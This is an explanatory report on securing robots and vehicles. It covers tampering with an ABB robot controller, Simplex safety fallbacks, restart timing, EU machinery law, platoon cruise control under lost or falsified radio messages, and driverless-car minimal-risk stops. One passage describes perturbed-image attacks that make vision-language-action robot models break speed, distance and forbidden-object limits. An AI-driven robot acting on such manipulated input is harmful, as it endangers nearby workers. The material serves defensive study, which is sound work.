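An integrator can accidentally weaken a worker's protection by entering too low a walking speed. An intruder in the robot's controller can deliberately change the same setting, as well as the arm's movements and the information on the robot's screen. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues at the university Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro, examined how such tampering could affect a common type of factory robot.

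### A false display on a caged arm

The robot was an ABB IRB 140, a six-jointed arm that carries up to 6 kilograms and has to work inside a cage. Its main computer plans the movements, and a second computer drives the motors. Operators program and start the arm with a *teach pendant*, a hand-held touchscreen. Weaknesses in the software let the researchers take over the main computer and the pendant across a network without a valid password. ABB has since fixed or mitigated the weaknesses the researchers reported.

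Quarta and colleagues judged the results against three requirements: a robot should measure and move accurately, keep its operators safe, and not damage itself.

| Requirement | Tampering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Altered control settings for one joint | The arm strayed from its path by less than 2 mm |
| Safety | Altered text on the pendant | The screen showed manual mode with the motors off, while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on |
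| Integrity | False calibration data | Not run, because it could have wrecked the robot; a technician who operates the arm confirmed the likely damage |

An error of 2 millimetres can ruin a part, and a badly welded car body may injure someone years later. The false display is a more immediate danger, because a technician who reads "motors off" may reach in to clear a jam, and the intruder can then start the arm at full speed. Quarta and colleagues expect a person to react too slowly to such a sudden movement.

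The robot's wiring limits the danger. Its safety board consists mostly of fixed circuits and relays that users cannot reprogram. The emergency stop and the key switch that selects manual or automatic mode connect directly to this board. In manual mode, the arm moves only while someone holds down a switch on the pendant. A technician who turns the key to manual before approaching is therefore much safer than one who relies on what the screen shows.

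ABB's YuMi, a collaborative robot that works beside people without a cage, changes operating mode in software. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but judging from its code, they thought an intruder could switch it to automatic mode without the operator noticing. Some manufacturers had moved the emergency stop into software or onto a wireless pendant.

Only 20 specialists answered the researchers' survey, but their answers suggest that few users were worried at the time. More than half did not consider a cyberattack realistic, and about three-quarters had never had a professional security assessment. The researchers also found 28 robots exposed directly to the internet.

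### Collaborative arms and robots driven by learned models

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) examines the safety electronics of the UR3, a small collaborative arm from Universal Robots, by taking one apart. It concludes that the chip running the arm's safety logic is unsuitable for safety-critical use, although the chip's data sheet lists industrial automation among its applications. An unsuitable chip makes the safety layer less dependable if the rest of the controller has been compromised, though it doesn't give an intruder a way in.

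Some newer robots run on *vision-language-action models*, which learn to turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to the images while leaving the instruction harmless. They counted three kinds of safety violation, adapted from ISO/TS 15066. The attack made the robot bring a dangerous tool too close to a person in 52% of attempts, exceed a speed limit in 67%, and touch a forbidden object in 50%. They tested two models in nine scenarios chosen because such violations were possible. The percentages therefore show how often the attack works in hazardous situations, but are weak evidence of how often a robot would hurt someone in ordinary use.

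A conventional safety controller could prevent some of these violations. A speed limit that relies on joint sensors does not use the camera, so it applies no matter what the model commands. A laser scanner can also stop the arm when a person comes near. Neither can distinguish a forbidden object from the one the robot is supposed to pick up, so neither would prevent the third kind of violation.

An intruder can also tamper with the controller that carries out the model's commands. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, warns that such attacks bypass high-level reasoning. Training the model to refuse dangerous instructions does not help if the controller alters the model's commands.

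Humanoid robots are harder to protect than fixed arms because the parts of their bodies that could hit something change with posture, and so does their ability to control their own motion. *Not an Accident* (2026) reports that researchers have paid little attention to weaknesses in humanoids' safety algorithms.

### The Simplex architecture

Learned models and large networked controllers are too complex to verify completely. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in a 2001 paper, accepts this and adds a second, much simpler controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes three parts: the complex controller, a safety controller that engineers have formally verified, and a decision module that chooses between them. They work together as follows:

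1. Engineers prove that the safety controller can keep the machine safe from any state in a certain *recovery region*.
2. The complex controller runs the machine in normal operation.
3. In every control cycle, the decision module measures the state and checks whether the machine would still be in the recovery region one cycle later, even after the worst possible command.
4. If it might not be, the safety controller takes over at once.
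5. After a passing fault, the complex controller can resume. After an attack, it should stay off until someone has restored its software.

Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second towards a boundary, with a worker on the other side. The safety controller can brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it needs 20 centimetres to stop. If the decision module waited until exactly 20 centimetres remained, a tampered controller could speed the arm up during the next cycle, and braking would come too late. The complex controller may therefore keep control only while

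*d* ≥ *vT* + ½*bT*² + (*v* + *bT*)²/(2*a*).

Here *d* is the distance left, *v* the speed, *T* the length of a cycle, *b* the strongest acceleration the motors can produce and *a* the braking deceleration. The first two terms give the distance covered during the cycle, and the third gives the braking distance from the speed reached at the end of it. If *b* is also 2.5 and a cycle lasts a hundredth of a second, the safety controller has to take over when 22 centimetres are left. If a cycle lasts a tenth of a second, it has to take over at 43 centimetres.

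The decision module doesn't need to determine whether the complex controller is faulty, under attack or working properly. An intruder who evades a fault detector by keeping the residual small gains no advantage against the module, provided its own measurements are genuine. However, the module may interrupt a controller that was about to brake anyway. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) notes that early designs used an ellipse as the recovery region. An ellipse makes proofs easier but can leave out many states from which the machine could still recover, so later work has tried to calculate larger regions.

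Engineers have applied Simplex to pacemakers, a fleet of remote-controlled cars and automated landing manoeuvres for an F-16 fighter. The original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three parts run on one computer and its operating system crashes, the safety controller stops too. Later versions put the safety controller and decision module on separate hardware. *S3A* (2012) adds a check on the computer's behaviour, so the safety controller can take over before a tampered program affects the machine's motion.

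Tests of Simplex do not always include an attacker. The evaluation in *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) covers only random failures and assumes that the safety controller never fails. *BlueBox*, a design described in *Systemization of Knowledge*, runs the safety controller on isolated hardware and blocks commands that would, for example, flip a drone.

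### What would defeat both controllers

A robot's safety-rated controller acts as both the safety controller and the decision module. It monitors conditions such as speed, distance to a person and the emergency stop, and usually responds by stopping the arm. Stopping is easy to verify and usually safe for a fixed arm.

The protection a safety-rated controller gives depends on how much it shares with the rest of the robot. The main computer in ABB's robot ran software checks on speed and position, but Quarta and colleagues found that an intruder who controlled the computer could easily bypass them. The wired safety board was better protected because it was separate.

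Controllers on separate computers can still fail together if they share sensors. If both take a person's position from one laser scanner, and it wrongly reports that the area is empty, neither will protect the person inside. Shared joint sensors create the same risk, because an arm that is 10 centimetres from its measured position can pass every check while crossing the boundary. Adding independent sensors of a different kind helps, as it does for vehicles with false readings.

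If the stop signal travels over a network the intruder controls, the intruder can block it. Designers can guard against this by making the arm stop whenever the signal that permits motion disappears. Blocking the network then stops the arm and halts production. A forged permission signal remains dangerous unless the receiver can verify where it came from.

Tampered settings may be the hardest problem, because a verified program with wrong numbers still does what its designers proved it would do. If someone changes the braking deceleration the safety controller assumes from 2.5 to 5 metres per second squared, the controller allows 10 centimetres for stopping when the arm needs 20. The arm then crosses the boundary at 0.7 metres per second with its brakes fully on. Understating the tool's weight can have a similar effect, since a heavier load takes longer to stop.

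Quarta and colleagues recommend digital signatures on configuration files, so that the controller rejects settings from anyone without the right key. They also suggest wiring a switch directly to the controller and requiring an operator to press it before a critical change takes effect. An authorised engineer can still sign a wrong setting by mistake, so someone has to measure the robot's stopping distance after a change.

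### Restarting a controller while the machine moves

Taking over from a tampered controller keeps people safe for the moment, but it leaves the intruder's program in place. Restarting the computer can remove that program. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) distinguishes restarts that follow a failure from preventive restarts of a system that still seems to work. Preventive restarts are useful against a hidden intruder because nobody has to detect the attack first.

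The machine has no controller during the restart, so the restart has to fit into the time before it leaves the recovery region. For the arm approaching the boundary at constant speed, that time is

*t* = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*).

An arm moving at 1 metre per second, 70 centimetres from the boundary, can go without control for half a second, or for 1.3 seconds at half that speed. If its computer took ten seconds to restart, the arm would need more than 10 metres of clear space at the higher speed. The longer the restart, the smaller the region from which the machine can recover. *Systemization of Knowledge* describes one design, *BFT++*, that uses brief resets and a backup controller, and relies on the machine's inertia to keep it stable in between.

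An arm can avoid this time limit by locking its brakes before the restart, but a humanoid can't because it has to keep balancing. If we treat a humanoid as a stiff pole with its weight 1 metre above the ankles, a lean of 1 degree would grow to 5 degrees in about 0.7 seconds. Its legs would probably give way sooner if the motors lost power.

Restarting only helps if the computer loads genuine software. The ABB pendant did not check whether its software was genuine, so a restart would have loaded the altered display again. The genuine copy has to be stored where the intruder cannot change it, or carry a signature that the computer checks before running it. Restarting also leaves the original weakness in place, so until someone fixes it the intruder may return within seconds.

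### Where security and safety practice conflict

Security specialists want to install a fix as soon as it is available, but safety engineers don't want to change software they have tested and approved, because a small change could affect how the arm stops. Updating a robot also halts production, which gives factory owners a reason to wait. Quarta and colleagues cite a vice president at FANUC, a robot manufacturer, who put the cost of unplanned downtime at up to $20,000 a minute. Robots also stay in service for a long time, so some known weaknesses never get fixed.

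With Simplex, engineers can patch the complex controller without repeating the safety proof, because the proof covers only the safety controller and decision module. *S3A* makes this point about upgrades in general. This approach works only if the patch does not change the shared settings and the safety controller stays small enough to need few patches itself.

Safety and security also place different demands on access. ABB told the researchers that its login system was meant more to prevent users' mistakes than to keep out attackers. A password on settings serves both purposes, but an emergency stop must work without a login for anyone who reaches it. Strict safety responses can also help an intruder disrupt a factory, since repeatedly triggering the robot's checks can keep it stopped.

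Security staff who discover an intruder may want to disconnect the machine from the network, but that is safe only if its designers planned for it. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, requires that losing the network connection or power does not create a hazard. A compliant robot should therefore stay safe even if someone unplugs its network cable in the middle of a movement.

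### When cutting power causes harm

Switching off the electricity also removes support from anything it was holding up. A vacuum gripper that loses power can drop its load, and a 6-kilogram part falling from 1.5 metres lands at more than 5 metres per second. If the arm has clamped someone, cutting the power may keep them trapped. A humanoid robot that loses power may fall on the person trying to stop it.

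The regulation requires an emergency stop to halt the dangerous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and to trigger protective movements where necessary. If a hand is clamped, for example, the arm could back away. The machine must not drop pieces it is holding, and some circuits may stay powered while the rest of the machine is isolated, for example to hold a part in place. A good design might therefore cut power to the arm's motors, lock the joints and keep the gripper closed.

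Releasing a trapped person is difficult when the controller can't be trusted, because a command to back away could move the arm the wrong way. The safety controller would need its own verified release movement, or people nearby would need a way to release the brakes by hand. Releasing a brake lets the arm sag under its own weight, so someone may have to support it first.

### What the standard and the law require

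When Quarta and colleagues did their work, robot safety standards did not explicitly consider deliberate tampering. The part of ISO 10218 for robot manufacturers, published in February 2025 (ISO, 2025), adds cybersecurity requirements "to the extent that it applies to industrial robot safety", with one clause on the robot's design and another on the instruction handbook. This scope includes an intrusion that could move the arm, but not one that only steals production data.

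The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding and more specific about tampering. It requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard either. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software it is running and collect evidence of any intervention in its software or settings, legitimate or not. Logs of these interventions and of safety software versions must cover five years.

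These duties address much of what the researchers did to the ABB robot, including the false display. The log should be kept where a compromised main computer cannot alter it, because evidence is less useful if the intruder can edit it.

Under the regulation, a self-evolving learned component that performs a safety function must go through one of the stricter assessment procedures. This requirement does not apply to a model that only plans movements if a conventional controller enforces the safety limits. Manufacturers therefore have a legal as well as a technical reason to keep learned models out of the safety layer.

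| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | New edition of ISO 10218-1 published |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU law on the security of digital products |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 11 December 2027 | Main duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for moving the AI Act's requirements for machines into the Machinery Regulation |

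In *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), the machine-tool association CECIMO and other trade bodies asked to delay the tampering rules until 11 December 2027, so that they would start together with the Cyber Resilience Act. The groups argued that the supporting standards would arrive only in late 2026 and that complying twice would be wasteful. They put the cost at over €1 million per machine platform, mostly for six full-time staff over two years. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, the European Trade Union Confederation had opposed an earlier version of the request, arguing that the hazards of remote access were already well known and that companies that had not yet acted would not use the extra time.

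The date of 20 January 2027 appears unchanged. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an August 2026 notice about the transfer of the AI requirements, still gives that date, and RISE's *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business*, from autumn 2026, does too.

Neither document changes much for robots already in factories. The ISO standard does not apply to robots made before its publication, and machines placed on the EU market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can remain on sale. A later software change brings new duties only if it is a *substantial modification*, meaning that the manufacturer did not plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for new protective measures. An ordinary security patch should rarely meet that definition, so owners of older robots can usually install one without treating the robot as a new machine. They still have to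 check that the robot stops as it did before.

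## Vehicles that follow each other by radio, and what they do when the link fails or lies

A radio link may be the only thing that makes it safe for a car to drive a few metres behind another on a motorway. If the link fails, the car can't stop as easily as a fixed robot arm, which can stay safe by stopping when someone unplugs its network cable.

Ordinary *adaptive cruise control* uses radar to measure the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is changing. The radar can detect braking only after the car ahead has begun to slow. In *cooperative adaptive cruise control*, the car ahead also transmits its intended acceleration by radio, so the follower can brake at almost the same moment. Vehicles that drive in a line this way form a *platoon*. They can drive closer together, which fits more vehicles on the road and saves fuel, especially for lorries.

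### Time gaps and string stability

Cars in a platoon usually aim for a distance that grows with speed:

*d* = *r* + *hv*,

where *r* is the distance at standstill, *v* is the speed and *h* is the *time gap* in seconds. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), a time gap of 0.25 seconds adds 6.25 metres to the standstill distance.

The time gap also has to keep small disturbances from growing along the line. Lei, van Eenennaam and colleagues, in *Impact of Packet Loss on CACC String Stability Performance*, call this *string stability*, meaning that an error in one vehicle's position, speed or acceleration must not grow as it passes to the vehicles behind. Suppose the first car briefly slows by 1 metre per second, and each follower slows by 10% more than the car in front of it. The tenth follower then slows by 2.6 metres per second and the thirtieth by 17. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *Resilient Control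 of Switched Vehicle Platoons under False Data Injection Attacks*, show that the kind of controller they study needs some time gap, because if each car tries to keep a fixed distance behind the car ahead, whatever the speed, the line always amplifies some slow disturbances.

### What the radio contributes

The best-known plan for losing the radio comes from Jeroen Ploeg and colleagues' *Graceful Degradation of Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control* (2015). *Graceful degradation* means falling back to a less capable way of working instead of failing outright. Their normal control law is

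*h* d*u*/d*t* = −*u* + *k*ₚ*e* + *k*_d d*e*/d*t* + *u*_ahead.

Here *u* is the follower's commanded acceleration, and *e*, which comes from the radar, is the actual gap minus the desired gap. The constants *k*ₚ and *k*_d set how strongly the car corrects an error, and *u*_ahead is the commanded acceleration of the car ahead, received by radio.

When the gap is right, the error *e* is zero and the follower copies the commands of the car ahead about *h* seconds later. Its speed lags by the same amount, which changes the distance as the time-gap rule requires, so the error stays near zero. Without the radio term *u*_ahead, the follower responds only after an error has appeared. According to *Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control subject to V2V impairments* (2018), this term can make up about 80% of the total control action.

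For slow disturbances, a follower without the radio term needs a time gap of at least √(2/*k*ₚ) to be string stable. With *k*ₚ = 0.2, that is 3.16 seconds. A larger *k*ₚ would shorten the required gap but make the car react more harshly to small errors. When the radio works, the minimum gap depends mainly on the message delay. A delay of 0.02 seconds allows a time gap of 0.25 seconds, while 0.15 seconds would raise the minimum to about 0.7 seconds.

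When messages stop arriving, the follower in Ploeg and colleagues' design uses its own radar to estimate the acceleration that the car ahead would have sent. It adds its own speed to the relative speed measured by the radar to get the speed of the car ahead, then estimates how quickly that speed is changing. Radar readings are too noisy to subtract one from the next, so a *Kalman filter*, which weighs each new reading against a prediction, smooths them. The smoothing makes the estimate late and somewhat too small. If the filter recovers a share *F* of a slow acceleration, the minimum time gap becomes √(2(1 − *F*)/*k*ₚ), or about 1.2 seconds when *F* is 85%.

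| Source of the acceleration ahead | Minimum time gap | Distance at 25 m/s, beyond the standstill distance |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 0.25 s | 6 m |
| Estimate from radar | about 1.2 s | 30 m |
| None (ordinary radar cruise control) | 3.16 s | 79 m |

Losing the radio therefore adds 24 metres to the distance with the estimate and 73 without it. Ploeg and colleagues also tested the fallback on real cars, where it damped disturbances noticeably better than switching to ordinary cruise control. *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes a newer method that reconstructs the missing signal with an adaptive Kalman filter, which adjusts itself as conditions change.

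In the terms used for other machines, the follower is fail-degraded. It keeps driving, and gives up road space and some fuel.

### While the gap is still opening

When the radio fails, the follower needs time to open the larger gap. If it drives 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead, it takes 12 seconds to widen the gap by 24 metres and 36 seconds to widen it by 73.

Suppose the car ahead brakes at 5 metres per second squared just after the link fails, and the follower's radar and brakes take half a second to respond. If both cars brake equally hard from 25 metres per second, the follower travels 12.5 metres further than the car ahead. The gap between them is only 6.25 metres plus the standstill distance. Even if the standstill distance is 5 metres, the follower hits the car ahead at a closing speed of about 9 km/h. A human driver who takes a second and a half to respond would do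 worse. With a gap of 6.25 metres alone, the cars would collide at a closing speed of 27 km/h just after the driver began to brake, so a driver cannot serve as a backup at these distances.

The follower could open the gap faster by braking hard, but this moves the danger to the car behind, which may have lost its radio too. A jammer can cut every link in a platoon at once. In a line of eight cars, each of the seven gaps would then have to grow by 24 metres, so the last car would have to fall back 168 metres. If every car drove 2 metres per second slower than the one ahead of it, the last would be driving at only 11 metres per second on a motorway. If the last car instead slows by only 2 metres per second in total, the line needs 84 seconds to spread out.

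*Robust model predictive cooperative adaptive cruise control* describes a system designed to handle lost radio messages. Each car transmits predictions of its intended acceleration, and the follower stores them. If a message goes missing, the follower uses the prediction it stored for that moment. Tests in experimental vehicles showed better control, including when messages were lost. The stored predictions are useful only while the car ahead does what it planned. If that car makes an emergency stop during the outage, the follower still has the old plan and can detect the change only by radar.

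A platoon also needs rules for choosing between fallbacks. Hasan, Al Ahad and colleagues, in *A Fault-Tolerant Controller Manager for Platooning Simulation*, describe "degradation cascades", in which a software manager switches the vehicle to progressively less capable modes. A single lost message shouldn't make a car leave the platoon, but several in a row should make it start widening the gap. *Fault tolerancy in cooperative adaptive cruise control* replaces fixed steps with a safe distance that the car continuously recalculates from its remaining sensor data. Either way, the car needs to be driving with more than the minimum gap for working radio before the fault occurs, so that it has some reserve.

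### When the message is false

A lost link is easy to notice. If messages normally arrive ten times a second, a follower can detect within about 0.3 seconds that three in a row are missing. A false message arrives on time and in the right format, so the follower has to check its content.

A cryptographic signature shows that a message came from a vehicle with a valid key and that nobody changed it on the way, but a compromised vehicle can sign a false report with its own key. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) points out that authentication alone does not stop falsified reports. It presents a simulator for studying how vehicles respond to attacks, including replayed messages, false identities and "ghost" vehicles that do not exist.

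Under Ploeg and colleagues' control law, a small false signal can use up a short gap. If the car ahead is holding a steady speed but its messages give an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the follower speeds up until the radar correction cancels the false term, at *k*ₚ*e* = −1. With *k*ₚ = 0.2, the follower settles 5 metres too close. A false acceleration of 1.25 metres per second squared would use up the entire 6.25-metre gap.

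The same radar can expose this attack. If the car ahead were really accelerating at 1 metre per second squared, it would be 2 metres per second faster after two seconds, and the radar would show it. By then the gap has shrunk by less than 2 metres. A short false report is harder to catch, particularly a report of acceleration sent just as the car ahead brakes hard. The follower could use radio messages only to brake earlier, and never speed up because of a radio message alone. An attacker could then no longer cause a collision with the car ahead this way, but could still make the follower brake unnecessarily, which is also the weakness of trusting the smallest of several distance readings.

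Eslami and Yu study a harder case, in which the controller gets the position, speed and acceleration of the car ahead entirely by radio. An attacker may corrupt every link, so a majority vote can't help. Each car therefore sends a second message, computed from its true state by a rule that keeps switching. The two cars share the switching schedule in advance.

In a simplified example, the true value is 10, and the rule alternates between sending the value itself and twice the value. The attacker adds 3 to the first message and 1 to the second.

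| Rule for the second message | First message received | Second message received | Second message minus what the first implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value × 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 − 13 = −2 |
| Value × 2 | 13 | 21 | 21 − 26 = −5 |

Switching the rule changed the mismatch by 3, which is the error in the first message. The follower subtracts it and recovers the true value of 10. This works for an attack of any size, as long as the attack doesn't change much between switches. Eslami and Yu prove that the error in the estimate depends on how quickly the attack changes. An attacker who knew the schedule could still hide a large error by changing the second message rapidly in step with the rule. A compromised car in the platoon would know the schedule, because it needs the schedule to send its own messages.

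They simulated a leader and seven followers, with all seven links under attack:

| False position | Smallest gap without the defence | Smallest gap with it |
|---|---|---|
| Swings slowly by about 20 m | 3.6 m | 25.9 m |
| Grows by about 0.35 m every second | 13.3 m | 25.9 m |

In another simulation, they compared their defence with a rule that discards the most extreme neighbour's data and averages the rest. With every link corrupted, the smallest gap was 9.4 metres under that rule and 25.8 metres under their defence. They acknowledge that the rule was never meant for a platoon without honest neighbours.

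The simulated cars kept a time gap of 1.2 seconds, or 29 metres at 20 metres per second, which is about what Ploeg and colleagues' cars need without radio. The simulations therefore don't show whether the method protects a platoon at the short gaps that make radio worthwhile. They also leave out lost messages, communication delays and limits on braking. The proof does not guarantee that the cars never collide.

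### The event-driven safe and resilient framework

An attacker can also change what a car does with correct information. *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers connected vehicles that receive genuine radio messages but whose acceleration commands are under attack. If the controller commands *u*, the car accelerates at *u* + *γ*, where *γ* is the attacker's signal and may grow exponentially.

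Their scenario is a lane change. Car B is behind a slow vehicle and has to merge into the fast lane between car A, which cooperates with it, and a car with a human driver, whose behaviour the controllers can't predict. Two parts of the controller share the work:

- A safety filter, built on control barrier functions, chooses an acceleration that keeps an oval region around each car clear. At 30 metres per second, the region extends 18 metres ahead and behind and 3 metres to each side. The filter recalculates when the cars have moved far enough or the human driver departs from the predicted path, which is why the framework is called "event-driven".
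- An adaptive term tries to cancel the attack. It pushes against any difference between the car's speed and its desired speed of 30 metres per second, and pushes harder the longer the difference lasts.

The filter needs the adaptive term because its calculations assume that the car accelerates as commanded, but the two can conflict. If the human driver cuts in and the filter slows car B to 20 metres per second, the adaptive term treats the missing 10 metres per second as the effect of an attack and pushes the car forward. Zhang and colleagues add this push after the filter has chosen its command, so the filter does not check the result. With the starting value used in their proof, the push soon reaches at least 1 metre per second squared, even without an attack.

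The proof has a similar gap. It shows that the speed error eventually stays within some limit, provided the filter can always find an allowed command. To rule out collisions, it relies on the filter's ordinary guarantee, which holds only if the adaptive term closely cancels the attack at every moment, and the proof doesn't show that it does.

In the simulation, car B completed the lane change in about 6.5 seconds and every protected oval stayed clear. Zhang and colleagues compared this with one earlier controller that had the same kind of safety filter but no adaptive term. With the earlier controller, under the same form of attack, car A accelerated to about 15 metres per second above the desired speed, car B slowed almost to a standstill, and the human-driven car entered B's oval. The run ended after 4.3 seconds, before B had completed the lane change.

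The comparison supports the claim that a safety filter can fail when an attacker changes its commands. But the reported size of the failure can't be right. The paper's safety measure is a sum of two squares minus 1, so it can't fall below −1, yet the paper reports about −140 for the controller without resilience. The paper also places the human-driven car inside the protected region at 1.5 seconds, although the safety measure doesn't turn negative until 2.15 seconds. The comparison covers only one scenario and one rival controller, so it illustrates the safety added by the adaptive term more than it measures it.

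### Can an attack grow without bound?

A false position sent by radio could grow forever, because a number in a message can be wrong by any amount, but the engine, brakes and tyres limit a car's acceleration. Zhang and colleagues limit their cars' commands to between −7 and 3.3 metres per second squared, but the attack on car B starts at 5. If it grew by a factor of e every two seconds, it would reach about 130 metres per second squared by the end of the lane change, which is thirteen times the acceleration of gravity and more than any road car can achieve by accelerating or braking.

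The adaptive term has the same limits. To cancel an attack of −5, it would have to command at least +5, which the car can't deliver. Zhang and colleagues describe exponential growth as a worst case over a short time, and plan to add the behaviour of real actuators in future work. Without those limits, both the attack and the defence can use more force than a real car can produce.

A realistic worst case is closer to a runaway actuator. If an attacker holds the engine at its full acceleration of 3.3 metres per second squared and the brakes still work, the car can slow at 7 − 3.3 = 3.7 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance from 25 metres per second then rises from 45 to 84 metres. If the attacker also controls the brakes, no adaptive calculation in the same computer will stop the car. It would need a separate way to brake or to cut the engine's power. Small attacks can also be dangerous,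 as the false acceleration of 1.25 shows. A good test would include attacks that are small enough to pass the car's checks and timed for when the gap is short.

### What researchers have tried on real vehicles

The evidence is stronger for methods that handle a lost radio link than for those that handle false messages. Researchers have tested both the radar estimate and the stored predictions on real cars, while the defences of Eslami and Yu and of Zhang and colleagues have run only in simulation.

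*Cyber resilience of connected and autonomous transportation systems (Phase I)* (Noruzoliaee and Nazari, 2025), a university survey funded by the US Department of Transportation, points to a similar imbalance. The field experiments it cites concern false satellite-navigation signals and include a detector that compares the satellite position with other sensors. For radio links, researchers have used real on-board units to record the effects of flooding the channel with messages, which provides realistic data for detection software. The survey names no road test in which a platoon defended itself against false messages. It does cite researchers who took over a car's steering, brakes and acceleration through its internal network, so attacks on a car's commands are possible in practice.

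Noruzoliaee and Nazari find that claims of resilience often rest on narrow evidence, because studies use different attacks, private data and different measures of success. Trials on public roads raise problems of safety and liability, since they could put people 6 metres behind a car that is sending false braking reports. Connecting real controllers and radios to simulated traffic is a practical next step. This would test a defence against real message delays and computing limits, but not against worn brakes or a wet road.

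## How a driverless car is designed to stop when it cannot continue

A car in a platoon that loses its radio link can usually keep driving, but farther behind the car ahead. A driverless car that loses part of its own braking, steering or power may have to end the trip, with no driver to help. Its computer has to choose a place to stop, get there with whatever still works, and wait. Engineers call this stopped state the *minimal risk condition*, and the driving that leads to it a *minimal risk manoeuvre*.

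### From the fault to a choice of manoeuvre

Suppose a driverless car is travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) when one of its two power supplies fails. Each supply feeds one computer, one brake circuit, one steering motor and half of the sensors. The car could slow by 8 metres per second every second with both brake circuits, but only by 4 with one.

The surviving computer detects that the other has gone silent. If it waits a fifth of a second to rule out a brief glitch, the car covers 5 metres in that time. It then checks how hard the car can still brake and steer, and how far the remaining sensors reach in each direction. It has four options:

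- continue the trip at reduced capability, for example at a lower speed
- pull over onto the shoulder or leave the motorway
- stop in the current lane
- brake at once, in a straight line if the steering has gone.

The main argument against continuing is that the car has no spares left. If the remaining steering motor fails on average once in 10,000 hours, the chance that it fails is 1 in 10,000 during another hour of driving, but about 1 in 1.5 million during a 24-second manoeuvre to the shoulder. These figures assume that the two failures are unrelated. If the first supply failed from overheating, the second may fail within seconds, and the car should stop sooner.

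*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) assigns a response to each type of fault in a hypothetical driverless car. The car may keep driving after losing a camera, a radar, a lidar, a computer, or one of its two network or power paths. It must stop if a steering or braking actuator fails, or if messages inside the car arrive too late. Under these rules, the car on the motorway must stop because the failed power supply disabled a steering motor and a brake circuit.

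### Stopping in the lane or 300 metres further on

A car travelling at 25 metres per second and braking at 4 metres per second squared needs 25²/(2 × 4) = 78 metres and about 6 seconds to stop in its lane. If the road has no shoulder here but has one 300 metres ahead, the car could hold its speed for 222 metres and then brake at the same rate, stopping on the shoulder after 15 seconds. It could also brake at about 1 metre per second squared the whole way, which would take 24 seconds.

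| | Stop in lane | Stop on the shoulder |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 78 m | 300 m |
| Time | 6 s | 15 to 24 s |
| Steering | Follow the lane | Follow the lane, then move across to the shoulder |
| Sensing | The lane and the road ahead | Also traffic beside and behind, and whether the shoulder is clear |
| Power | 6 s for the brakes, steering, one computer and forward sensors | 15 to 24 s, with side and rear sensors as well |
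| Position afterwards | In the path of traffic | Beside the traffic |

Even a stop within the lane needs some steering if the road bends. On a bend with a radius of 1 kilometre, a car that brakes in a straight line for 78 metres ends up 3 metres to the side of the lane's path, which is most of a lane's width. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), a standard for these manoeuvres, therefore treats a *straight stop* and an *in-lane stop* as separate types, the two simplest in its classification.

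A sensor failure may rule out stopping on the shoulder or force the car to approach it more slowly. If the remaining sensors reach only 50 metres ahead, the car should drive no faster than 20 metres per second, the speed from which it can stop in 50 metres. If they no longer cover the side, the car can't check for a motorcycle before moving across. Some planning software treats any area the sensors cannot cover as occupied by an obstacle, so the car stays out of it.

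A car that stops in its lane can be hit from behind, so driving on to the shoulder is usually safer while the steering and sensors still work. A driver approaching at 25 metres per second who notices the stopped car from 100 metres away, takes 1.5 seconds to react, and brakes at 4 metres per second squared would hit it at about 40 km/h. If the car were on the shoulder, the same driver would go past. Reaching the shoulder takes another 9 to 18 seconds of driving, while a recovery truck may take an hour to arrive.

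A slower vehicle can reasonably stop immediately. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives the example of a low-speed urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar. At 5 metres per second, the shuttle would need only 3 metres to stop. For a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, BSI suggests moving to the hard shoulder, slowing gently and switching on the hazard lights.

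### What the definitions leave open

The most widely used definition of a *minimal risk condition* comes from J3016, a document by the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. It is a "stable, stopped condition" to which a user or the automated driving system may bring the vehicle to reduce the risk of a crash when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". A commentary from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains that the term covers where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. At Level 4, a car drives itself without a human fallback, but only under the conditions it was built for, which J3016 calls its *operational design domain*.

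*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares several definitions of this condition and finds that they differ over who or what brings the car to it. The definition in ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that can arise even when every component works as designed, doesn't specify this. In ISO/TR 4804, the automated driving system brings the car to the condition. In Stolte and colleagues' definition, a built-in safety mechanism does so in response to particular events. The difference matters most when the automated driving system itself has failed, because a crashed computer can't carry out an emergency stop. Brettin and colleagues accept any system capable of the manoeuvre, including a separate one used only for that purpose.

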